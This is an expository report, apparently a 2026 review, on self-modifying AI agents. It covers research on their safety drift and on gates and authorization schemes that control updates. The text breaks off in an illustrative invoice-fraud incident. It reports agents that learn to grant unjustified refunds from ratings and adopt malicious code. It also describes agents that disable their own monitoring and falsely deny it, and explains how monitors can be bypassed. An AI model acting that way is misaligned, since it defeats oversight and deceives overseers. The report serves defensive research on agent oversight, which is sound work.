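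Shao and colleagues also gave agents records of earlier cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including how well each action had worked. In more than 60% of cases, several leading models repeated whatever had earned good ratings, even when it was wrong for the new case. A medical agent whose records showed success in calming anxious patients told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the records, none of the models did anything unsafe in these cases. However, the researchers wrote the records themselves, so this test measures how agents use misleading records, not how often they would acquire them.

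In a longer simulation, a customer service agent built up its own memory over 100 conversations, and the researchers tested it after every ten. Its behavior was stable for the first 50 and then suddenly became much worse. Between the 50th and 60th conversations, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A limit on gradual change might not help here, because the agent can go from safe to unsafe in a single update. An approver would have to notice one harmful lesson, like the invoice agent's note about a supplier's new account, among dozens of ordinary ones.

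Agents wrote programs as tools for one task and reused them where they were unsafe. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack archives and later use it on an archive that an attacker has built to overwrite the computer's system files. Across eight models and 25 such cases, the agents behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, with a range of 56% to 76%. Agents were even worse at judging other people's programs. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular open-source projects, the best model rejected only 7.28% of the projects. An instruction to assess safety first raised that to 69.0%.

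Shao and colleagues found a more gradual decline in safety in models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. The decline occurred even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. After training, one model responded safely to 59.5% of a standard set of harmful requests. Extra safety training raised this to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. SESG also trains on data that language models write, but it starts again from the base model each time and tests the result on earlier threats.

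### Did the results hold up?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, repeated the memory and tool experiments on 11 newer models, which have since been superseded. The clearest effect was in customer service. Without the memory, ten of the models never behaved unsafely and the other did so in 10% of cases. With it, ten models behaved unsafely in 90% to 100% of cases. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never behaved unsafely in any of the four fields, so misevolution through memory is not inevitable, at least in these 40 test cases.

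In the tool experiments, the 11 models reused programs unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases and adopted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted 86%, so a model that resists one kind of misevolution may be vulnerable to another. A safety reminder cut Claude's rate to 3% but had almost no effect on some other models.

Liu and colleagues also found a case in which self-modification seemed to help. They let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. They then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and attacked each model with 30 prompt injections. The attacks succeeded less often against all four, and the rate for the most vulnerable model fell from 53% to 33%. One likely reason is that 34 of the network's 100 most popular posts were about security. An agent that read about other subjects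 might have changed differently.

Other groups have found related problems. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on tasks that alternated between malicious and harmless. All 21 saved unsafe procedures as reusable skills. In 15, the agent later caused the same harm in a new session with only harmless tasks. Because these agents had received malicious tasks, the experiment is closer to poisoning than to spontaneous drift. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded much less often after researchers removed an agent's accumulated memory, which suggests that the memory was responsible.

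*SEABench* (2026) criticizes the original study for comparing agents before and after learning without tracing individual failures to particular things they had learned. Some failures might have happened anyway. This matters in the later study's sales cases, where 10 of the 11 models were unsafe 40% to 80% of the time even without memory. It matters much less in customer service, where nearly all the models had an unsafe rate of zero without memory.

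*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that even a complete record of an agent's updates can fail to reveal drift if the criterion for accepting updates has also changed. For example, if SESG's test requests changed along with its guardrail, the scores could stay at 97 while the guardrail became worse at stopping the original attacks.

### Gates for updates to personal agents

By late 2026, researchers were testing gates that check a general agent's update before it takes effect. These gates are limited by the evidence they use. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that has to reach a destination without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. Two updates get the agent there with the same score in the same number of steps, but with one of them it knocks the sushi aside. A gate that checks only these two measures cannot tell the updates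 apart, whatever its thresholds. Two versions of Sangfor's guardrail with the same F1 score can likewise behave differently.

DoppelVet, the proposed solution, looks for an alternative update that would give the gate exactly the same evidence but make the agent behave visibly differently. It runs both updates from the same starting point and asks a language model whether the update under review is riskier than the alternative. It asks twice, with the order reversed, because such models can favor whichever option comes first. If DoppelVet finds no suitable alternative, it leaves the agent unchanged.

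Duan and colleagues measured how often a checking model scored a harmful update as riskier than a safe one. Averaged over nine models, DoppelVet raised this rate from 76% to 94% for small programs in simulated grid worlds, and from 68% to 83% for memories in simulated customer service. They also ran a loop of ten successive updates in the grid worlds. The agent's safety got worse at some point in 30.39% of runs without DoppelVet and in 0.43% of runs with it, and no run with DoppelVet ended in a worse state. This loop directly tests accumulated drift, although a grid world is much simpler than an office mailbox.

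Kicker's *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a gate for changes to the instructions of a personal health assistant that reads its owner's email. A new version must remain useful, and its risk score in its worst category of violation must be at most 0.1 and no higher than the current version's. The rule has no allowance like SESG's 5 points, so small permitted losses cannot add up in the worst category. Other categories can still get worse. If the assistant's worst fault is making unauthorized commitments, a new version could disclose more private information and still pass, as long as disclosure did not become the larger problem. The scores also come from a limited number of runs, so a slightly worse version could pass by luck.

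The researchers tested the gate with two deliberately risky changes on three models. One change encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers on its owner's behalf. The other also told it to empty the inbox, share requested details and stop asking questions. The gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts. On Qwen3-14B, the weakest model, this prevented a clear increase in successful attacks. The assistant gave in to 21 of 140 attacks under its original instructions, but to 39 or 55, depending on the change, when it adopted one without the gate. Eight of the 20 rejections were on GPT-5.6 Sol, where the changes caused at most one violation in 140 attacks, and seven of those eight were for lack of usefulness. These eight rejections are therefore weak evidence that the gate can recognize danger.

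The gate was better at rejecting changes than at repairing them. All 20 attempts to fix a change by adding standard safety clauses failed. In a separate experiment, having a language model rewrite the instructions for GPT-5.6 Luna cut successful attacks from 9 in 84 to none. A handwritten rule about the owner's authority worked equally well, and whoever has to approve the instructions can read it in a minute.

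Kicker also found that removing something an assistant has learned can be difficult. The researchers deleted an entry about a trip from the assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone. After the assistant had been idle for 11 minutes, the entry was back, probably because a background process had extracted it again from the original messages. If the invoice agent wrongly noted that a supplier had confirmed its new account, the company might have to both delete the note and keep the agent from learning the same thing again from the email that misled it.

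## Can an agent approve its own update?

Under several proposals from 2026, an agent may propose a lasting change to its own memory, tools or instructions, but someone or something outside the agent decides whether to keep it. Many accounts departments separate duties in the same way, so the clerk who adds a new supplier cannot also approve the first payment to it. This guards against honest mistakes as well as fraud, because a second person may notice what the first one missed.

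### Separating the proposer from the approver

*L3M* (2026) describes a harness in which an agent may edit the file that controls how a program is built, but only a person can approve the edit. The approval is a hash of the exact text the person read, so any later edit cancels it. An agent may grant permissions to agents it creates, but never to itself. When an action is risky, one model proposes it and another model, which has no tools, judges it.

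An agent that proposes, tests and endorses a change using overlapping evidence can create a self-confirming loop, according to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). The invoice agent might note that a supplier has confirmed its new account, check the note against the email that prompted it, and conclude that the note is accurate even if the email is fraudulent.

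*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that an agent cannot edit. When the agent does badly at a task, it writes itself a new rule. The gate then replays up to three past failures and two past successes with the rule in force. It keeps the rule if the relevant score improves by at least 0.05 (on a 0-to-1 scale) in one of the failures and no score in any replayed case falls by that much.

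Across 16 runs with four models, the gate rejected 383 rules after replaying old cases. Of these, 211 (55%) improved the failure that prompted them but damaged something that had worked before. An agent that kept every rule that fixed or eased its latest problem would have kept all 211. Some of the rejections may have been mistakes, because agents' scores vary from run to run and the researchers did not measure whether a second replay would give the same result. Agents with the gate and its repair loop completed more of their tasks than ordinary agents in all 16 comparisons, although the difference was statistically clear in only two. The researchers assumed that the agent was not trying to deceive the gate.

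A second approver adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an agent and its reviewer each miss 10% of harmful changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% get past both, but if both run on the same model and miss the same changes, 10% do. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that different evaluators can share blind spots.

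The agent might also control its reviewers. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an update approved by several certifiers with different names, all controlled by the agent that proposed it. Their protocol therefore judges a certifier's independence by who controls it. The prototype takes the list of controllers as given and does not verify anyone's identity, so a company would have to add that check.

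Changes to the evaluator or the update procedure need stricter separation. Gong and colleagues want approval of such changes to stay with an authority that the update cannot modify or replace. In their example, a coding agent that saves an unsafe shortcut as a skill affects the tasks that use it, but one that changes the procedure for admitting skills to skip the security checks can affect every later update. Similarly, if Sangfor's system could lower its guardrail's release score from 95 to 60, all later versions would face the weaker test.

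### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no fully automated gate, even one outside the agent, can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. They assume that the gate always reaches a decision and that an agent can run any program.

The proof starts with an agent that gives the wrong answer to some question. Its proposed replacement runs the gate on its own code and chooses its answer based on the result. If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement gives the wrong answer, so the gate has accepted an update that is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the replacement gives the right answer, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Hiding the gate's code makes such a replacement harder to build, but one still exists.

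This is a worst case, and a practical gate can avoid it by testing a limited number of candidates, each for a limited time. The gate can then measure the test score exactly, but the score can still mislead. In a construction by Moser and colleagues, applied here to 20 tasks with a time limit, the first agent does all 20 tasks correctly but too slowly to count, so it scores 0. Each update speeds up one task, breaks another, and passes the gate. After ten updates, the score has risen to 10, while the number of tasks the agent can do has fallen from 20 to 10. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

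The theorem applies to any automated gate, whoever runs it, so it does not by itself justify an outside approver. But the troublesome replacement must be able to predict the gate's decision, which is easy for an agent that runs its own gate. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, so it does not show whether people decide any better.

### Which changes a grant survives

If authorization were tied to a hash of the whole configuration, the invoice agent would lose its authorization every time it wrote a note. But if no change cancels the authorization, a version of the agent that nobody has approved may use permissions the company gave to an earlier version.

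Zhang and Zhang proposed a middle course in July 2026, which they call authorization continuity. When a user grants authority to an agent, the grant fixes:

- The transition envelope, a list of the kinds of change that the grant survives. The company might include notes about paid invoices but not a switch to another model.
- The effect ceiling, B, which is the set of all effects the agent may ever cause under this grant. Each effect combines a kind of action with what it touches, such as reading the orders database.
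- The initial active authority, P₀, which is the part of B that the agent can use at the start.
- The evidence needed before the active authority can expand.

A monitor outside the agent enforces these terms. After a change that the envelope doesn't list, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if that action is one the agent has always been allowed to take. After a listed change, the grant continues and the active authority may change too. At time t, the system proposes a new set of permitted effects, P_t^prop, and the monitor keeps only those that are also in the ceiling:

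P_t = P_t^prop ∩ B

An agent can always give up permissions without evidence, but gaining a permission or exchanging one for another requires the specified evidence. Only a new grant from the user can add anything to B, whatever the evidence.

An agent may need different authority at different phases of a task, even when nothing about the agent has changed. Sending a batch of payments to the bank has very different consequences from preparing it, but the agent uses the same model, tools and instructions for both. A hash of its configuration would therefore be the same in both phases. The envelope can distinguish them because it also covers moves from one phase to another.

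### A ceiling that no change can raise

Zhang and Zhang prove a non-amplification theorem, which holds that no change to an agent can lead to a protected effect outside the ceilings that users have issued. It has four assumptions:

1. Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
2. The monitor does not underestimate any action. The effects an action really has, Eff(a), are all among the effects the monitor checks, Req(a).
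3. All authority in use, including authority that one agent passes to another, is within a ceiling that a user issued.
4. The monitor is outside the agent's control.

The proof is short. The monitor allows an action a only if Req(a) is contained in the active authority, so

Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P_t ⊆ B

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The first step is the second assumption, the next is the monitor's rule for allowing actions, and the last follows from the intersection with B. The first assumption rules out effects that bypass the monitor, and the fourth ensures that the monitor applies its rules.

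Zhang and Zhang's proof, like the one in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The earlier-named proof covers a fixed contract, while Zhang and Zhang's lets an agent's working permissions grow and shrink as the agent changes, without weakening the outer limit.

### A new network tool in mid-task

Suppose the invoice agent is checking a bill from an unfamiliar supplier and finds a tool that looks up companies in an online register. It installs the tool before finishing the task. The company's grant has this ceiling:

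B = {read mail, read orders, pay up to $5,000, query the register}

So far only the first three effects are active. The new tool can query the register, but it also sends a copy of each invoice to the tool's maker. The proposed authority is therefore

P_t^prop = {read mail, read orders, pay up to $5,000, query the register, send invoices to the tool's maker}

The monitor first checks the envelope. If the envelope doesn't list new tools, the monitor suspends the grant, and the agent can't pay even an ordinary invoice until the company decides what to do. If it does list new tools, the proposal is an expansion, so the monitor looks for evidence. The company might have required a security review signed by an employee. Without that review, the agent keeps its three original permissions.

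After the review, the agent may query the register but may not send invoices to the tool's maker, because that effect is not in B. If the tool cannot do one without the other, the monitor blocks every call to it. The company would then have to issue a new grant with a higher ceiling or find another tool.

Zhang and Zhang use a similar example to explain why the second assumption is necessary. Suppose the harness loads the tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs the local program it has always used to match invoices to orders, but the program's output now goes to the new tool's server. The monitor classifies the action as local and allows it. Every run sends out more data, and nothing limits the number of runs. The monitor has applied its rules correctly to an outdated description of the agent. Before using this scheme, a company should find out whether its monitor is notified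 of changes.

Listed changes can also be harmful in combination. A grant might allow the agent to add software libraries and edit settings, and doing both might open a network connection that neither would open alone. Zhang and Zhang call this the main open problem in their model. They recommend that the monitor estimate, before each action, everything the agent could now do with its permissions. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so to be safe the monitor has to overestimate, and it will sometimes stop harmless work.

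### What the theorem leaves out

An agent can stay within its ceiling and still be one that the company would no longer approve. The theorem would hold for both of the Claude models that responded in opposite ways to requests to pay twice. The company's grant would pass from one model to the other unless the envelope's list of allowed changes left out a change of model. Even an allowed change can make an agent unacceptable. An envelope that allows new memories, for example, also allows the accumulated lessons that led one customer service agent to start granting unreasonable refunds.

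The theorem also doesn't establish that permitted actions serve the user. For example, a $4,900 payment for goods that never arrive is within the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang leave it to a separate judge to decide whether an action fits the user's goal, but they do not build one. They note that a cautious judge would reject some legitimate actions.

Several permitted actions can have a combined result the user never meant to allow. An agent might read a confidential price list under one grant and email a supplier under another. Both effects are within a ceiling, but the email could disclose the prices. Zhang and Zhang's detailed model adds a budget of protected actions to limit repeated payments. If the company allowed ten payments per grant, it could lose at most $50,000.

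Copying an agent can multiply its authority. In an example from Zhu and Wang, an agent that may spend 100 units produces two successors, and each inherits the full limit. Together they can spend 200 without either exceeding that limit. Zhu and Wang's protocol instead divides the unspent amount between the successors and deactivates the original in the same step. It also treats a restored old version as a new agent that does not get back money already spent or permissions since revoked, so an agent cannot renew its budget by rolling itself back.

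The company still has to choose the ceiling. A high ceiling weakens the theorem's guarantee, and a low one interrupts useful work. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing it, and they have not measured how often harmless changes would suspend a grant.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

In Zhang and Zhang's model, an agent's authority can shrink at any time, but nothing forces it to. They expect authority to rise to the ceiling and stay there unless unused permissions expire. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a system that narrows authority when the evidence for it stops applying.

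The system counts evidence only if it is valid and applies to current conditions. In Shajari's main example, a company has tested a trading agent under certain assumptions about how much prices move. When a severe disruption hits the market, the test results are still valid but no longer apply. The system might then lower the agent's trading limits, require a person to approve each trade, or let the agent only make recommendations. It can restore the agent's authority if new evidence supports doing so, but never above the ceiling the user declared.

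The same could happen to the invoice agent if the company had tested it only on English invoices and then began buying from German suppliers. The system might cut the agent's payment limit from $5,000 to $500 until someone tested it on German invoices. An update to the agent's memory or skills could also mean that old tests no longer apply, and Shajari does not assume that an agent keeps its authority after such a change.

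An action can become unauthorized while it waits in a queue. Shajari's system therefore numbers each version of an agent's authority. If the system approves an order under version 41, and version 42 then narrows the agent's authority, the order needs a new approval before it can go through.

Shajari identifies Zhang and Zhang's model as the closest to this one. The table shows that the two systems respond differently to change. It also includes three simpler policies that Zhang and Zhang discuss.

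| Policy | Response to a change in the agent | Outer limit on authority |
|---|---|---|
| Full access for a session | None | None |
| Confirmation of every action | The user judges each later action | The user's latest decision |
| Earned autonomy | Good performance brings more authority | The highest stage the agent can reach |
| Authorization continuity (Zhang and Zhang) | An unlisted change suspends the grant | The ceiling fixed in the grant |
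| Assurance-conditioned authority (Shajari) | The system recalculates authority from the evidence that still applies | The ceiling declared by the user |

Surapani and colleagues discuss another possibility, requiring a new authorization only after a significant change in what the agent can do. Installing a browser extension that can read login cookies would probably count. This rule would reduce interruptions, but someone would have to decide in advance what "significant" means.

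Shajari's approach suits conditions that a computer can measure, such as price movements. It is harder to apply to invoices, because somebody has to specify when each test stops being relevant, and the system has to detect when that happens. In prepared scenarios in simulated trading, Shajari's prototype narrowed and restored authority and rejected outdated orders as designed. The tests did not measure whether this would prevent losses in a real market.

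### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents doing routine coding tasks inside the company had weakened systems meant to detect misbehavior. One then falsely told its user it had not. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them.

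The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior." OpenAI suggested that it might be "benign" over-persistence in completing a task, and is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The company had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

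The two agents in effect authorized changes to their own oversight by deciding that an instruction about something else covered those changes. We can't tell from a few incidents how common this is, and the oversight systems involved were meant to detect misbehavior, whereas Zhang and Zhang's monitor approves each action. But the incidents are a good reason to question the theorem's fourth assumption. If the permissions an agent needs for ordinary work also let it alter its monitor, the theorem no longer applies, whether the agent is hostile or merely overzealous. Zhang and Zhang recommend that the system stop when anyone or anything changes its enforcement, and that such changes require approval from an authority outside the agent.

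The false denial is a problem for anyone who approves updates by reading an agent's summary of its work. Such a reviewer would have had no reason to look for the missing monitor. Comparing the files before and after the task would have been safer.

### The case for some self-approval

A strict rule against self-approval would take a lot of reviewers' time and might not work well. If the invoice agent writes 40 notes a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer would see a harmful note about once every 25 days, and few people would still be reading carefully by then. Zhang and Zhang cite this fatigue as a reason not to ask users about every change, although they do not measure it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* also keeps evaluation separate from proposing, but doesn't require a person to approve every low-impact update.

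Self-approval is also fast. An agent that could approve its own repair might avoid most of the losses that build up while a new filter waits overnight for a reviewer.

An agent could also plausibly judge code better than a tired reviewer, but the evidence in earlier sections is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted far fewer malicious software projects after a safety reminder, so it could recognize most of the danger but often did not look for it without one. Newer models may do better, and the tests did not compare models with human reviewers.

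The most rigorous form of self-approval is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the change will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it achieves its goals. As long as the proof system is sound, the machine never accepts a change that lowers its expected utility. But Moser and colleagues show that any approval test of this kind must miss infinitely many real improvements. Such a test would also be of little use to the invoice agent, because no proof can establish that a supplier's email is honest.

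The main reply to these arguments is that an agent cannot tighten its own security bound with evidence it can produce itself. Suppose the ceiling is $5,000 per payment, but the invoice agent starts with a limit of $500, which rises to $5,000 after 50 correct payments. An attacker who controls the agent can have it make 50 correct payments and then steal $5,000. The initial $500 limit therefore doesn't protect a company that can't afford to lose $5,000 on one payment.

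The lower limit still helps against honest mistakes, because an agent that can't match invoices to orders won't reach 50 correct payments. To make it a security bound, the company has to require something the agent cannot produce, such as the finance director's signature or a test that someone else runs. By the same reasoning, if an agent can remove its last limit by performing well, the company has no guaranteed limit, even on the first day.

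This reply allows self-approval within the ceiling, B. False evidence can at most give the agent all the authority in B, which the company has already accepted as a possibility. If the company can tolerate the worst that the agent might do within B, it can therefore let the agent keep its own notes.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* distinguishes permission to store information from permission to use it in later actions. The agent could be allowed to write "this supplier confirmed its new account, no need to ask again" as long as the payment server still required a person's approval before paying into the new account. If the note let the server skip that approval, the agent would be approving a change to its own limits.

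## Who should approve which kind of change?

The company can leave note-taking to the agent as long as the payment server still requires a person's approval for new accounts. It also has to decide who approves a retrained filter, a reworded instruction or a new tool. Published schemes offer four arrangements: a person approves every change, the approver depends on the risk, somebody approves a range of changes in advance, or a change takes effect at once and somebody reviews it later. Most of these schemes concern an agent's actions, such as deleting an email. They also fit updates, but an update affects many later actions, so a mistaken update usually does more harm than a mistaken action.

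### Approving every change or reviewing it later

Approving every change is simple and leaves a clear record of who agreed to what, but reviewers get tired. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* blames automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment, and argues that people should audit an agent's rules and guardrails instead of its individual transactions. Speed is another problem. Witts (2026) reports in *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* that Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSousa, called a human in the loop "just too slow" for many defense processes when the attacker is an agent. Google benefits from this view because it sells security services, but the 22-second hand-offs between criminal groups support it for emergency responses.

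Standing rules let the most overreach through in Yan's experiment, which is evidence against using them. But someone reading 40 notes a day for a year would probably do worse at approving items one by one than Yan's participants did over 18 actions. A security team would also probably write better rules than the participants did.

Reviewing changes later takes less of people's time but leaves a bad change in force until somebody finds it. Suppose an auditor checks a random tenth of the agent's changes every Friday. Each harmful change has a 90% chance of escaping that check, and those the auditor catches have been in force for three and a half days on average. This may be acceptable if mistakes are easy to undo. IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the conference advised automating reversible, high-volume defensive tasks and keeping human approval for high-risk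 actions. An update can be harder to reverse than it looks, because restoring last week's filter does not bring back payments already sent.

### A named owner and an expiry date

Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes a way to set approval by risk. A security leader keeps a table with one row for each workflow in which an AI agent's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse. Each row records five decisions about that workflow. Zeltser designed the matrix for security teams but notes that it also suits agents that pay invoices. A row for changes to the invoice agent's mail filter might look like this:

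| Decision | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent may add a rule that lasts up to 24 hours; a person approves each removal |
| Accountable person | The head of security |
| Gate (where a person can approve, override or undo) | An on-call engineer can cancel a new rule |
| Residual risk | The filter may delay genuine invoices |
| Reevaluation trigger | Two genuine invoices delayed by more than a day in one quarter, a new model, or March 31, 2027 |

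The matrix has five levels of autonomy, which Zeltser adapted from the levels for self-driving cars. In a summary for SANS, a security training organization, Zeltser describes them as Manual (a person does everything), Advisory (the AI recommends), Supervised (a person approves each action), Conditional (the AI acts within limits and a person handles exceptions) and Independent (a person audits afterward). The biggest step is from Supervised to Conditional, when the AI starts acting without approval for each action.

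Zeltser sets the level of autonomy separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, based on how far a mistake could spread and how quickly someone could reverse it. A company can therefore sometimes give an agent more autonomy by making its actions easier to reverse. For example, an agent that moves suspected phishing messages to a recoverable quarantine needs less supervision than one that deletes them.

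This is more precise than sorting whole systems by autonomy, as Amazon Web Services does with the four scopes described in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025). The invoice agent would be in a single scope, although recording a payment and adding a payee need different approval. Even Zeltser's categories are too broad for updates, because "write" covers both a harmless note and a rule about bank accounts.

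The expiry date is especially useful because nothing in Zhang and Zhang's model forces an agent's authority to shrink. In Zeltser's scheme, every grant of authority ends unless someone renews it, and a significant change in the agent's model reopens the decision early. But the scheme also lets agents earn autonomy through a good track record, so the company still needs an effect ceiling that no track record can raise. The company also has to enforce each row of the matrix through software settings or manual checks, because the matrix only documents what was decided.

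### Responses approved in advance

On December 1, 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents to break into networks faster and in greater numbers. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) advises organizations to name the people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. A person still acts, but the organization decides before the incident which actions are allowed.

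*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) goes further and lets software act without a person's approval. A language model investigates an alert but can't change anything itself. It has to submit a report in a fixed format to an ordinary program. Before blocking any network traffic, the program checks that the report has the required fields and that the requested action is on an approved list. A third check, that the target appeared in the records the model read, took place only after each run, although the researchers recommend doing it beforehand.

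The researchers ran 18 simulated attacks on a small company network. In 13 of them, the model's report passed and the system blocked the attacker 26 to 76 seconds after the investigation began. By then the attacker had taken over one machine and stolen nothing. In the other five, the attacker took over seven machines and stole four files. One of these five failed because the model did not confirm the attack, and four failed because its final answer contained no valid report. In one of those four, the model had written eight reports earlier but left the report out of its final answer. Rejecting a malformed report can therefore be unsafe, because it can leave an attack running. GPT-5.2, the newest of the three models tested, succeeded in all six of its trials.

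Barbieri and colleagues included no trials without an attack, so they could not measure how often the system would block legitimate traffic. The approach also works better for a request to block one address for a day, which a program can easily check, than for a retrained filter, because no fixed format can describe everything the filter will do.

Retrained filters need a release gate, which admits a new version only if it passes set tests. A staged rollout often follows. *Black Hat USA*, from the research and advisory firm ISG, recommends treating fixes written by AI as operational changes, with testing, approval, rollback plans and a responsible person. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance on which measurements a gate should use in different settings, but lists agents that change themselves as an open challenge. A gate can run unattended, but whoever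 chooses its tests and thresholds in effect approves every version that passes.

### What governments recommend

ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security center, wrote the joint guidance that warns against giving agents broad access, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Much of its advice applies to updates:

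- Restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and never let an agent modify its own privileges.
- Let designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.
- Require several agents to agree on moderate-stakes actions, and a person as well for high-stakes ones.
- Introduce agents in phases and keep earlier versions, so that operators can return to behavior they know is good.

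Agreement among several agents is weak evidence if they run on the same model. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a patch-installing agent with broad access to company computers. When an insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs because its permissions allow this. The software that installs updates therefore needs narrow permissions.

The joint guidance does not assign an approver to each kind of update, and more specific guidance is still being prepared. NIST, the US standards agency, plans sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposed in October. ("Super intelligence" is the term US agencies must now use for AI.) In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on August 20 that calls for sandboxing,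 human oversight and tight access control. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. CyberMaterial's *NCSC Releases Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC also wants organizations to decide who owns an agent and who approves its permissions before they deploy it.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends a written policy that sets out how to respond to defined scenarios, with software to enforce those responses automatically. These voluntary practices mainly concern training and evaluation, though the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy highly capable agents. The practices cover incidents in which nobody, including an attacker, told the agent to act as it did. They would probably cover the case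 of OpenAI's agents that weakened their own monitoring, but they would not cover an invoice agent that obeyed a hidden instruction.

### Tighten automatically, loosen with a signature

Automatic restrictions and a ban on agents raising their own privileges together suggest a simple rule. A defense may make the agent stricter on its own, but making it less strict requires a person's signature. If A is the set of actions the agent may take now and A′ is the set after the change, the change can be automatic when

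A′ ⊆ A

Any other change needs approval. This rule lets the defense respond within seconds, and an attacker who takes over the defense cannot use it to give the agent new powers. An honest mistake only delays some work, as with the removal of a payee.

A program can apply this test to a list of permissions but not to a retrained filter, which may catch 500 new attacks and let through three that the old one stopped. The company could avoid this by keeping the old filter and adding the new one, so that a message must pass both. Both filters would have to hold whole messages rather than delete parts of them, since deleting a sentence can change what the agent pays. False alarms would also accumulate as filters were added, so someone would eventually have to approve a single replacement. If each filter wrongly holds 1.5% of genuine mail and their mistakes are unrelated, two filters hold about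 3% and ten hold 14%.

### Attackers who want the block

The main objection to the rule is that attackers can choose what the defense blocks. A rival of the company's paper supplier could get the supplier blocked by emailing just ten fraudulent invoices in its name. The supplier's real invoices would then go unpaid, and it would stop delivering paper. If someone did this with 60 suppliers just before payday, the accounts department would be under pressure to release all the payments at once, and one of them might be going to a thief.

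Tightening restrictions can also weaken security. Barbieri and colleagues warn that a network block can affect update services and monitoring channels. An attacker who triggers a block on the update server can stop the company from installing the real fix.

It is unclear how often attackers would do this, but defenses can also block too much unprovoked. Sangfor's original guardrail did, and so did some of the responders in Nyberg and colleagues' tests. Companies that adopt the rule therefore need to limit what automatic tightening can do.

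One possible limit is to have each automatic block expire after 24 hours, which returns the agent to the last version that people signed. This loosens the defense without a new signature, but only to a state that someone has already approved. An attacker could restart the block by sending another email, so the company should also cap the total time each supplier can be blocked automatically, perhaps at 24 hours per week, and have a person decide on anything longer. The system should alert that person well before a block ends, or an attacker can wait for it to end and try again.

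Another limit is on scope. In one PocketAgents trial, the same outside address carried ordinary monitoring data and the attacker's commands on different ports (numbered channels). The model's request covered only the attacker's port, so monitoring could continue. The company could similarly hold changes to a supplier's bank account without holding all of that supplier's invoices. It could also allow at most five automatic blocks at a time, which is 2.5% of suppliers if it has 200, and have the sixth alarm call the on-call engineer. An attacker might trigger five blocks as decoys before targeting a sixth supplier, so the payment server's own limits still matter.

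The company can also guarantee a minimum service that no automatic defense can stop. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents keep working in part when some of their functions fail. For the invoice agent, the minimum might be payments to accounts that have not changed for 90 days, up to each supplier's usual monthly total. A criminal who had taken over one of those accounts would keep receiving money until a person stopped the payments, so an employee must be able to suspend the minimum service.

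### One attack, from detection to permanent fix

The following incident combines these schemes, and its times and test results are illustrative. The company runs a copy of the invoice agent in each of its 20 branches. Overnight, emails arrive in the names of three suppliers, each giving a new bank account and claiming that a colleague has already confirmed the change by phone. The agent repeats this claim in the approval requests it prepares for employees, who might then approve the new accounts without calling the suppliers.

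| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2:10 a.m. | A detector notices three account changes in ten minutes | Nobody yet |
| 2:11 a.m. | The payment server holds account changes for the three suppliers for 24 hours | A fixed check, using a list of responses the head of security signed earlier |
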